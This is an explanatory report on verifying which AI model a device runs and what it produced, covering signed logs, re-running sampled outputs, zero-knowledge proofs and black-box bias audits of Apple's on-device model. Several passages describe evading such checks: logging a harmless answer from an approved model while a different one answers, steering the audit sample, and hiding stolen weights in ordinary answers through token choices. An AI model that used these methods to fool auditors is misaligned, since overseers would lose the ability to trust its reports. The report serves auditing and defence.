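A device can lose records by accident. If it gives the answer before saving the record, a crash in between leaves an answer with no record. Saving the record first prevents this but makes the user wait. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured this delay with RuntimeGuard-AI, a program that checks each request against a rule, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the record had reached permanent storage.

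Beshane ran the program on an Apple M4 Pro, a laptop and desktop chip, with four requests in progress at a time:

| | Typical time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the rule, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, not yet safely stored | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, safely stored | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Storing each record safely made requests about 113 times slower than leaving the record unsaved. That is a serious delay for a busy server but hardly matters on a personal device. Much of the 16 milliseconds was spent queuing, because the program saves records one at a time to keep them in order. With one request at a time, the wait was about 4 milliseconds, so someone who asked 1,000 questions a day would wait about four extra seconds in total. Phone storage may be slower, but a language model typically takes seconds to answer, so the delay is not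 a good reason to skip saving the record first.

Restarting was also fast, taking two-thirds of a second to open and check a log of 100,000 records, or 100 days of such use. These measurements replace less reliable ones from an earlier paper. Beshane rebuilt the system because its released prototype hadn't reproduced the performance that paper reported.

If RuntimeGuard-AI can't save a record, it stops working instead of leaving a gap in the numbering. TRACES similarly keeps a program paused until the auditor confirms its report, and both approaches carry the same risk for a device that must not stop.

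The receipts can also expose truncation. Someone who has the receipt for entry 4 can demand that the operator produce that entry. This works when a hospital gives each patient a receipt with an AI-written report. On a personal phone, though, the person who receives the answer is usually also the person who might delete the record.

Beshane leaves out of scope several attacks that would be easy for a dishonest device holder: restoring an older copy of the log, replacing the program, and sending requests to the model by a route that bypasses the program. RuntimeGuard-AI also accepts the model's name from the app without checking it. An auditor would need to combine RuntimeGuard-AI with attestation and a hardware counter.

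### What a hash can prove

Storage space is not much of an obstacle either. A compact record might need 8 bytes for the time, 96 for the hashes of the question, answer and model, 32 for the device and its settings, and 64 for the chain hash and the tag. That adds up to 200 bytes. At 1,000 inferences a day:

200 bytes × 1,000 × 365 = 73,000,000 bytes, or 73 megabytes a year

This is about as much as a few dozen photographs. A separate TPM signature on each record would add a few hundred bytes, so a year of Vinjam and Narukulla's certificates would take up more space, but still well under a gigabyte. A year of full text would also fit on a modern phone, taking up about 1.1 gigabytes if each question and answer together came to 3,000 characters.

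Designers leave the text out of the log to protect privacy, which greatly limits what investigators can prove with it. Suppose a fraud victim gives the police a message, and they hash it and search the log of a suspect's phone. If they find a match, they know that the phone recorded exactly this text as an answer, and when. If the suspect changed even one comma before sending the message, the hashes won't match. If the police have no message to start from, they can learn from the log when and how often the phone recorded answers, but not what the answers said.

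Hashes don't fully protect privacy because, as with PAL\*M's evidence, anyone can confirm a guess at a short text by hashing the guess. Adding a secret random number to each text before hashing prevents this, but the auditor then needs that number as well as the text.

A more useful log would also record what the safeguards did. In PerceptFence's design, the log records each action the filter takes, such as removing an access key from the screen, without storing the key. An AI phone could record that its guardrail blocked a request in the category "fraud". An auditor could then count the blocked requests and see whether they had suddenly stopped, a possible sign that someone had disabled the guardrail. Harmful requests that the guardrail missed would still look like ordinary ones in the log.

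### The recorder in an automated car

UN Regulation No. 157, an international standard for vehicle approval, already requires carmakers to install a recorder of this type in cars that can steer and brake by themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving, is separate from the older crash recorder that stores speed and braking around an impact.

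The recorder logs a fixed list of events. It makes an entry when the driver switches the system on, takes over the steering or fails to respond, and when the system asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious fault. Each entry gives the type of event, the reason where there is one, the date, and the time to within a second. It must also be possible to tell which software version the car was running. The regulation doesn't require video or a continuous record of the journey.

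The entries stay in the car, and the recorder overwrites the oldest ones when its memory is full. A note to the regulation recommends room for 2,500 entries, enough for about six months of driving. The data must survive a severe crash, remain readable if the car's main power fails, and be protected against manipulation, including erasure.

The regulation requires a standard way to read the data but leaves the rules on who may read it to national law. In Germany, Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act lets the authorities that punish traffic offences request the data. The car's keeper must also arrange for other people to receive it if they need it for a legal claim after an accident. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. German law also adds the car's position to the record, so the loss of privacy depends partly on the country.

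This recorder can be so simple because it only has to show whether the person or the machine was driving. An AI device could keep an equally narrow log, with an entry each time it loads a model, changes the system prompt or switches a guardrail on or off. That might be only a few entries a day. With a hardware counter, the log would show if the holder ran version B all month and loaded version A the night before an inspection, but it would not show what anyone asked the model.

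After a car crash, investigators know which recorder to read and when, and the car is usually still at the scene. Investigators of AI devices often lack both advantages. For example, someone who receives a fraudulent message may never learn that AI wrote it, let alone on which phone.

### Privacy and access

People other than an auditor might read a record kept on a device, such as a thief, an employer, a jealous partner or a police officer at a border. Ditio encrypts its logs partly because even the times at which someone used a camera are sensitive. Times of AI use can be just as revealing, for example if someone consults a health assistant at three o'clock every morning. Many people choose on-device inference partly to avoid leaving such a record.

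Keeping records for a shorter time reduces the danger but also the value of the log. A 30-day limit would be too short for an investigator who learns of a trick three months after people began using it, but the AI Act's six months would be enough. The device can delete expired entries from a hash chain as long as it keeps the hash of the last deleted entry, so that the auditor can check the remaining chain.

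Encrypting the entries may protect them better. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with a key that the device derives from *A*ⱼ and then erases. Neither a thief nor the phone's owner can then read the earlier entries. The key also depends on the entry's type, so the trusted computer can let an auditor read the guardrail's actions, for example, but not the text of conversations. An auditor who lies about an entry's type gets a key that doesn't work.

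But whoever runs the trusted computer can read everything. Ditio has the same problem, since its users have to trust both the auditor and the server that holds the keys. One remedy would be to split the first key between a regulator and a data protection authority, so that neither could open a log alone. A court could still order both to cooperate, and a government that controls both could open any log.

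The case for local records is strongest where an organisation uses AI to make decisions about other people. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program, for example, has no access to the device and may need the log to challenge the decision. A sealed record of models, settings and guardrail actions, kept for six months, intrudes very little on the employer's staff. A log on a private phone would mostly record the owner's affairs. It would expose millions of people to some risk, and a fraudster could avoid it by running an open-weight model in an app that keeps no log.

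## Re-running a random sample of outputs

A log entry can list model 7c41 as the source of an answer that another model wrote, because a hash chain protects an entry only after the device has recorded it. An auditor with a trusted copy of model 7c41 can test the entry by running the copy on the same prompt and comparing its answer with the original. Repeating every answer would take a lot of computation, but a random sample is enough to estimate how many entries are false.

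### Commit first, draw afterwards

The method relies on a commitment, a hash that binds its maker to data revealed later. Suppose a clinic's tablet answers 10,000 questions in a month:

1. For each answer, the tablet saves the prompt, the text of the answer, the model's hash and the settings. The settings include the seed, a number that determines all the random choices the model makes while writing.
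2. At the end of the month, the tablet combines the hashes of all entries into a Merkle tree. It sends the auditor the root and the number of entries.
3. The auditor draws some entry numbers at random, for example 412 and 7,733.
4. The tablet hands over those entries, each with the hashes that link it to the root.
5. The auditor runs the trusted copy on the same prompts with the same settings. If the result differs too much from the recorded answer, the entry is irregular.

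The draw has to come after the commitment. If the clinic knew the numbers in advance, it could use the approved model for questions 412 and 7,733 and a different one for the rest. If it learned them at the end of the month but before sending the root, it could replace those two entries with new ones from the approved model. Once the auditor has the root, a replaced entry would no longer match it. The auditor also has to count a missing entry as irregular, or the clinic could delete entries that came from a different model.

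The clinic must not be able to influence the draw either. An offline device could calculate the draw from the root, so that nobody has to send it random numbers. But a dishonest holder could then change a trivial detail in one entry, calculate a new root, and repeat this until the draw misses every irregular entry. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) accounts for such retries in a system that checks random parts of the computation behind a cloud model's answer. The system checks 315 parts with a self-calculated draw, which is enough to withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts, and 153 with random numbers from outside, though for a weaker guarantee.

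The seed needs similar protection. A holder who can choose it could try thousands of seeds until the approved model happens to write the text they want, and the re-run would match. The device could instead derive each seed from the entry's number and a random number that the auditor supplied at the start of the month.

### How many checks an auditor needs

If a share *p* of the outputs is irregular, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

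1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each check catches an irregular output only with probability *d*, the auditor replaces *p* with *d* × *p*. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one irregular output.

| Share of irregular outputs | Every check reliable | Checks catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

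The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of outputs once that total is large, so auditors can check a smaller share of a big system's outputs. A data centre that sends out a terabyte of text a day in messages of 2 kilobytes sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them are irregular, checking one message in 5,000 would turn up about 1,000 irregular ones. A phone that gives 1,000 answers a day needs three days just to produce 3,000 answers. For the clinic's tablet, the auditor needs only about 2,600 checks if 0.1% of entries are irregular, because no entry is checked twice, but that is still a quarter of the month's entries.

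An auditor could instead check one answer from each of 3,000 phones. This gives the same certainty about the phones as a group, but almost none about any particular phone.

If *n* checks find nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that the irregular share *p* is below about 3/*n*, which comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 5% and solving for *p*. If each check catches an irregular output only with probability *d*, the limit rises to about 3/(*d* × *n*). After 3,000 clean checks, the limit with perfect checks is 0.1%, which would still allow about 500,000 irregular messages a day in the data centre.

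False alarms can be a bigger problem than missed cases. If 1% of honest entries fail the check and 0.1% of all entries are irregular, 3,000 checks produce about 30 false alarms and three real findings. The auditor therefore needs a more precise second check before accusing anyone.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up billions of products for each token, and different chips and programs add them in different orders.

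The order of additions can vary even on one machine. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU splits up the additions in whichever way is fastest for that batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that models therefore give varying answers to the same prompt even when they always choose the highest-scoring token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites the lab's finding that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 such runs.

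These rounding errors rarely change a token, but one changed token can alter the rest of the answer, because the model continues from different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again in batches of changing size. The two versions of an answer usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but soon had little in common after the first difference. An auditor who compared whole answers would therefore reject many genuine ones.

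### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues solve this by comparing the answers token by token with the same seed. To choose the next token, a language model gives each candidate a score. Many programs then add a random number to each score and pick the highest total. For candidate *i*, with score *ℓ*ᵢ and random number *g*ᵢ, the total is:

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

*T* is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the output. The seed fixes every *g*ᵢ, so the auditor can reproduce these values exactly, and only rounding can make the totals differ.

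The auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into the trusted copy in a single pass. This takes much less computing than writing the answer again, with a typical gain in speed of three to five times. At each position the copy continues from the recorded text, so one changed token doesn't spoil the comparison of the rest. If the device recorded token *a* and the copy would have chosen token *b*, the difference is:

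*δ* = *z*_b − *z*_a

The difference is zero when the tokens agree, as more than 98% do in honest runs. Rounding can change which token is chosen only when the candidates' totals are nearly equal, so differences in honest runs are usually small. An altered model causes larger differences, and more of them. Karvonen and colleagues cap extreme values, average the differences over many tokens, and compare the result with averages from known honest runs.

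The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and two types of data-centre GPU. The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a batch of irregular tokens scores worse than a batch of normal ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the AUC for detecting a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights was 0.9993 after 300 tokens.

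A stricter version of the measure counts only thresholds that wrongly flag less than 1% of honest batches. It gives these values for the same model:

| Deviation | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

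The method missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from different chips, and rounding differences between the chips had just as large an effect as the temperature change. When the auditor used the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

The seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, an auditor can check the average probability that the approved model assigns to the recorded tokens. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by running a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, which brought the average back to normal, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the model.

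A failed check doesn't identify the cause of the failure. In November 2025, the researchers tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature set to zero so that no seed was needed. Two services scored close to what they advertised and three differed more. Two of those three used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. An auditor of a phone would also need the exact system prompt, because without it a phone running the model it is claimed to run could fail.

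### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Tokens give little information when both models choose the same one, so Activation-DiFR compares the models' activations instead. The device uses a random formula to compress the thousands of activations for each token into a few numbers, which it saves as a fingerprint. The auditor applies the same formula to the trusted copy's activations and measures the distance between the two fingerprints.

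Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997. The fingerprints took up 25% to 75% less space than those of an earlier method for the same purpose, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025).

However, a fingerprint shows only that someone ran the approved model on the text, not that the model wrote it. A cheat could write a message by hand, feed it into the approved model and save valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

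### Stolen weights hidden in answers

The same comparison can reveal data hidden in a model's outputs. An intruder who controls a company's server might smuggle out the model's weights inside ordinary answers, for example by choosing between two equally natural words to send a 0 or a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much data an intruder could send this way without a re-run detecting it.

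With the seed fixed, rounding leaves the choice of token open at only about 2% of positions. If two tokens are acceptable at each of these positions, a 1,000-token answer can carry about 20 bits. Without a check, the intruder could choose any token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 and send about 17 bits per token.

In tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an intruder might find prompts that leave more choices open. They also assume a trusted, append-only log of every input, output and seed, and a random sample that the intruder can't predict.

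Someone who has the phone usually has easier ways to copy the weights. The calculation is more relevant to a closed network whose staff may take AI-written reports out of the building, since a compromised model could hide secrets in those reports. It also shows that the seed leaves little room to alter an answer.

### Making inference repeatable

If inference always gave the same result, the auditor could look for an exact match. Thinking Machines Lab proposed making inference repeatable with GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These programs work, but Gond and colleagues found them slow. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole server's throughput dropped from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

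LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes the latest ones in groups of a fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction, and the system recomputes tokens only for requests that must be repeatable.

Both approaches give exact matches only on the same type of hardware. Whole-number arithmetic removes this restriction, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts language models into versions that use only whole numbers, with some loss of quality. For Qwen2.5-32B, the converted model's top-ranked token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and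 school mathematics.

### What works on a phone

A phone usually handles one request at a time, so changing batch sizes should cause few differences. The variety of phones is a bigger obstacle, because the same model may run on the main processor, the GPU or the NPU of dozens of different chips, each with its own rounding. Karvonen and colleagues tested only data-centre GPUs. An auditor could keep a reference phone for every common chip, or accept larger differences from all phones and miss small changes to the model.

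The trusted copy also has to be the same compressed file that the phone uses. If the auditor ran the 16-bit original, every phone correctly running a 4-bit model would fail, because Token-DiFR is good at detecting that difference.

Many answers on phones are short. A suggested reply of ten tokens is far too short to identify 4-bit weights, so the auditor would have to combine about 30 replies to reach 300 tokens. The result would then apply to the whole group, and averaging could hide a single irregular reply. The numbers of checks calculated above assume that the auditor can judge each output separately, which is realistic for long answers or for a completely different model, but not for a slightly altered model that writes short answers.

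The most serious difficulty is that the phone must keep a temporary log of every prompt, answer and seed until the draw. After each weekly draw, the phone could delete everything the auditor didn't select, but until then the log would carry the privacy risks of any local record. The auditor would also be able to read the selected conversations. The auditor could reduce this intrusion by re-running them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that releases only the score.

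A holder could also run both models, using the unapproved one for the real answer and the approved one to write a harmless answer for the log. Song argues that cloud providers gain nothing from running the right model afterwards, because they cheat to save computing power and this would use as much as honest service. That doesn't deter a phone's holder who wants to hide something, since an extra answer takes a few seconds and some battery power. The auditor can detect the substitution only by comparing the log with evidence from elsewhere, such as a report that a patient received. On a closed network, the auditor could also use a sample of traffic.

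The auditor can also test the guardrail by re-running the approved filter on each selected question and answer. If it blocks an answer that the phone delivered, the phone's filter was probably switched off or altered at the time.

### Proofs that need no re-run

The auditor in all these methods needs the weights, the prompt and the seed. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true, someone else can do the work and keep the data secret. For a language model, it works roughly like this:

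1. The prover, the computer that ran the model, commits to the weights and to all intermediate results.
2. A set of equations describes every multiplication and rounding step.
3. Random numbers, fixed only after the commitment, combine the equations into a few. If even one of the original equations is false, the combined ones almost certainly fail.
4. The auditor checks a short proof that the combined equations hold.

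These proofs were impractically slow until recently. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core, from a preprint that didn't describe its experiment. Karvonen and colleagues cite another system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. According to Solberg, it processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Each proof is about 18.8 megabytes and hides the weights. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a 1,024-token text. It also doesn't check random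 choices, and an answer that someone has cut short still passes. Song puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of an answer, including the random choices and the decision to stop. It proved an exchange of 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving 3,000 such exchanges would take about 77 hours and cost roughly $190, so an auditor could afford a sample. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the computation, and secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

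Both systems prove a whole-number version of the model instead of the one companies normally run. FlashProve-Next works with the normal version by checking random parts of the computation and allowing for rounding. Its guarantee is looser, because with the default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. It needed 450 seconds of GPU time for an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Song has not yet proved that this fast version is zero-knowledge.

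*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also describes random checks within a single answer. The prover commits to all intermediate results, then reveals only those along a random path through the model. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. The protocol reveals some of the weights, and a single path can easily miss a small change.

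Phones can't yet produce full proofs. FlashProve needs about 260 gigabytes of main memory and Sable up to 188, while the best-equipped phones have 24. Even small models are slow to prove without a GPU. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Small took 104 seconds with 32 processor threads and only 16 tokens of text, and Apple's smaller on-device model has about 24 times as many weights. A hospital could have its own server prove a random sample of its tablets' answers, so that no conversation leaves the building. The tablets would still have to keep their prompts until the sample is drawn.

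The proof would also have to hide the phone owner's prompt and the answer from the auditor, who may well have the weights. FlashProve and FlashProve-Next instead hide the weights from customers who know the prompt and the answer. The same mathematics allows the change, with hashes in place of the text, but developers would have to build it.

### The right model for the wrong purpose

*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes how a treaty that pauses AI training could use these methods. Inspectors would use re-runs or proofs to check that computers were running only permitted models. They would also need other ways to find undeclared computing, because a sample contains only what the device recorded.

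Even with a complete and honest record, a re-run can't show whether a use was permitted. If the approved model wrote a fraudulent message, the re-run will match the record. A random sample of 3,000 from 10,000 entries has a 30% chance of including a single such message. If the message is sampled, the auditor has to read it to recognise the fraud, which isn't possible if a zero-knowledge proof hides the text.

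## Testing the device from outside

To re-run a sample, an auditor needs the device's records and a trusted copy of the model, which their holders can refuse to provide. But an outsider can buy a phone, send its model inputs that differ in one detail, and look for patterns in the answers. This is called black-box testing because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs.

### An audit of Apple's summaries

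Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, summarises notifications, messages and emails on hundreds of millions of devices. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, describes an audit of the on-device model behind it, which then had about 3 billion weights. AI Forensics needed no special access because Apple's Foundation Models framework lets outside developers use the model. It wrote an app with the framework and collected the model's summaries of texts chosen for the test.

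The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes how AI Forensics wrote 200 news stories that stated the main character's ethnicity, made four versions of each, and had the model summarise every version ten times. The 8,000 summaries included the character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. In a separate test with 200 real BBC headlines, the summaries kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69%.

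The largest test used more than 70,000 short scenarios about two people with different professions, with a pronoun that could refer to either. A correct summary would have kept the pronoun ambiguous. The model picked one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a surgeon. Random choices would have matched the stereotype about half the time.

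Another 900 scenarios covered eight other characteristics, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. One text said that one of two clients had tested positive, without saying which, and the summary named the gay client. AI Forensics ran the same scenarios on Gemma3-1B, an open-weight Google model a third the size of Apple's:

| | Apple's model | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an invented association | 15% | 6% |
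| Share of these that matched a stereotype | 72% | 59% |
| Stereotyped associations per 1,000 summaries | 108 | 35 |

A model this small can therefore make far fewer such mistakes. The difference between 72% and 59% is less certain. If each scenario ran once, Gemma's 59% comes from only about 54 summaries, which is too few to distinguish it from chance.

### Ambiguous on purpose

AppleInsider considers the ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw in the research, because real messages may not contain them. AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions, not naturalistic notifications".

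The texts had to be ambiguous because a clear sentence would have left the model nothing to guess. But the 77% applies only to ambiguous texts. If one notification in 1,000 were ambiguous in this way, the model would make a stereotyped guess in about 0.05% of all summaries. That would still be about 500,000 a day if the devices summarised a billion notifications daily. The audit can't provide the real numbers because it tested what the model tends to do with certain texts without measuring how often users receive them.

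An artificial test can also create a pattern of its own. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) gave Apple's server model identical CVs under different names and asked it to choose a candidate. It answered that it couldn't choose. When they forced it to, it always picked the first candidate, whatever the name. An auditor who always put the same name first would have mistaken this for racial bias.

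Neither AppleInsider nor The Decoder reports a reply from Apple to the audit. Apple did respond to an earlier BBC complaint about a summary that falsely said a murder suspect had shot himself. According to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*, Apple promised to label the summaries more clearly and encouraged users to report unexpected ones. It later switched off summaries for news apps. User reports can expose a false headline, but few people would check whether the original message said that the nurse was a woman.

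### The interface and the finished feature

Apple (2025) says the framework gives direct access to the model at the core of Apple Intelligence. The finished features add other parts to that model. Apple (2024) said it had trained separate adapters, or sets of extra weights, for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* mentions adapters for summaries in the 2025 generation too.

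Outside developers get a more general model than the one that summarises notifications. The tutorial *Getting Started with Apple's Foundation Models* explains that the default setting loads the base version of the model. Apple's own guide, *Foundation Models*, lists a general text model and one for tagging content, but none for summarising notifications.

The audit's results therefore apply most directly to other companies' apps that use the general model to write summaries. Apple's notification adapter could make the bias weaker or stronger. Apple tested its first summary adapters on 750 responses for each use and reported that they avoided amplifying sensitive content in over 99% of targeted adversarial examples. Amplifying sensitive content is a different problem from guessing who a pronoun refers to.

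An auditor could test the finished feature by sending messages to the phone from another one and copying the summaries off the lock screen. This is slower, but it also tests the adapter and Apple's own instructions. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) examined the finished rewriting tool and its friendly, professional and concise styles.

The auditor also needs to know whether the device or a server computed an answer. On macOS 15.4, Dittmar and colleagues found that rewriting and automatic email previews ran on the device, while longer summaries and suggested email replies came from Apple's servers. The system didn't show which it was using and had no setting to allow only local models. An auditor can check this by disconnecting the device from all networks and seeing which features still work.

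### Identifying a model from its answers

Black-box tests can also help identify which model is running. Researchers developed these tests for cloud services, where a provider might charge for one model and secretly use a cheaper one for some requests.

One method, model equality testing, compares the service's answers with those of a reference copy. The auditor puts the same prompts to both several times and measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If *S* is the average similarity, the difference between the service *A* and the reference copy *B* is:

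*D* = *S*(*A*, *A*) + *S*(*B*, *B*) − 2 × *S*(*A*, *B*)

If *A* and *B* are the same model with the same settings, their answers resemble each other as much as two answers from *A* do, and *D* is close to zero. But honest providers use different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, which change the answers. A strict test would wrongly flag many honest providers, while a lenient one would miss real substitutions.

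Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two. Their test works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the service 200 different prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. A trusted copy of the claimed model reads each answer and calculates the surprisal of every token, *s*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives it. Unlikely tokens have high surprisal.
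3. The auditor compares each answer's surprisal with the average *h* and variance *v* that the copy predicts for each token, and adds up over the whole answer:

   *z* = Σ(*s* − *h*) / √(Σ*v*)

A typical answer has a *z* near zero. The auditor finds the temperature at which the *z* values of all 200 answers add up as close to zero as possible. This largely removes differences that affect every answer, such as an undisclosed temperature setting. The auditor then counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3. The service fails if the count exceeds a limit set by running the same test on honest copies with 16 to 19 different settings. In the main tests, this limit was between 5 and 8 answers.

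Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, two open-weight models. No honest service failed more than 6.9% of its simulated audits. The researchers then replaced 10% of the answers with answers from another model. The table shows how often the test noticed:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Up to 30 tokens | Up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
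| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a close relative | 89% | 100% |

With 400 prompts, detection of the outside provider's Qwen3.6-27B rose to 62% for short answers and 93% for long ones. The developer's own version still went undetected every time when the answers were long. Each audit of 200 prompts cost at most 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

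Under the same conditions, Mei and colleagues tried model equality testing and a method that ranks each answer among 100 from a reference copy. Neither caught any of the substitutions it was tried on. However, they adapted both methods themselves and made them tolerate the same range of honest settings.

A service can fail the test even if it uses the right model. One service that advertised the right model added its own system prompt and failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Services with 4-bit weights nearly always passed audits with short answers, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is uncompressed. Mei and colleagues also cite research showing that a dishonest service can imitate another model's fingerprint.

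### What changes on a device

Mei and colleagues replaced at most 25% of answers, but a phone with an unapproved model would probably use it for every answer. A complete swap may not be easier to notice, because it shifts all the answers together and Mei and colleagues' temperature adjustment could remove much of that shift. The auditor should therefore also check whether the adjusted temperature is plausible for the phone.

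API-TAIL needs the weights of the claimed model, which are public for open-weight models. Outsiders briefly had something close to the weights of Apple's model, because Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* offered registered developers a toolkit with base-model files they could run on their own computers. An auditor would have had to check whether those files gave the same answers as the phone's compressed copy. The last version of the toolkit doesn't work with iOS 27.

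An auditor who doesn't have the model's weights can use a second phone as the reference. The auditor buys the same type of phone, installs the same system version and compares the two phones' answers with model equality testing. A difference suggests that somebody has altered the suspect phone. The comparison won't reveal a problem if the manufacturer has put the wrong model on every phone.

The auditor's control over the hardware also makes testing easier. A disconnected phone can't send difficult questions to a server, and its chip stays the same throughout the test. Local requests are free. Apple reported in 2024 that its model generated 30 tokens per second on an iPhone 15 Pro. At that speed, 200 answers of 30 tokens take a little over three minutes, and 70,000 take about 19 hours, not counting the time to read the prompts.

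Auditors may also be able to observe things on a device that they can't observe in a cloud service. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) examined the larger of Apple's current models on a Mac without opening any model files, because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. Standard macOS tools still showed which files the model read and how much memory and power it used. Simon found a 4.95-gigabyte file of weights in flash storage, and that the model ran on the NPU while the GPU stayed idle. The model's tokenization matched the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3. Substituting a different model would probably change some of these measurements, but retraining the same model might not change any.

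Sometimes the files are readable. In 2024, Willison wrote that a Reddit user had found what looked like the system prompts for several Apple Intelligence features in a test version of macOS. An auditor who has a feature's real prompt can make the general model behave more like the finished feature, but still lacks the adapter.

### When the model changes

Test results can go out of date quickly. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists new on-device models for iOS 26.4 in February 2026 and iOS 27 in June. AI Forensics published its audit in February too. That month's update also adjusted the guardrails to block fewer harmless requests. The bias may have grown or shrunk since the audit, and finding out would require a new test.

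Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to save the old model's answers before an update, because the old model remains available only during the beta programme. An auditor should do the same, and should also keep one phone that never updates so that they can still test the old model with new questions.

Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's server model between December 2025 and early March 2026, and repeated some of their earlier requests to check whether it had changed. They got the same results, even though Apple had announced a new model in January. A device auditor could repeat a small set of questions every week and run the full test again when the answers change, though a small set can miss a change that affects only one language or subject.

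Audit results can also depend on the hardware and the task. Apple's larger on-device model runs only on its most capable devices and uses a preset number of weights for each type of task, such as 1 billion for speech. An audit of summaries on one phone may therefore not apply to a cheaper phone with the same version of iOS, or to another feature on the same phone.

### Sending tests to devices in use

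Testing a newly bought phone can't reveal what is running on phones that people have used for a year. To find out, an auditor could ask their owners to install a testing app. The app would fetch questions from the auditor's server, run them on the phone's model and send back the answers. Because the auditor wrote the questions, the owner's conversations could stay private.

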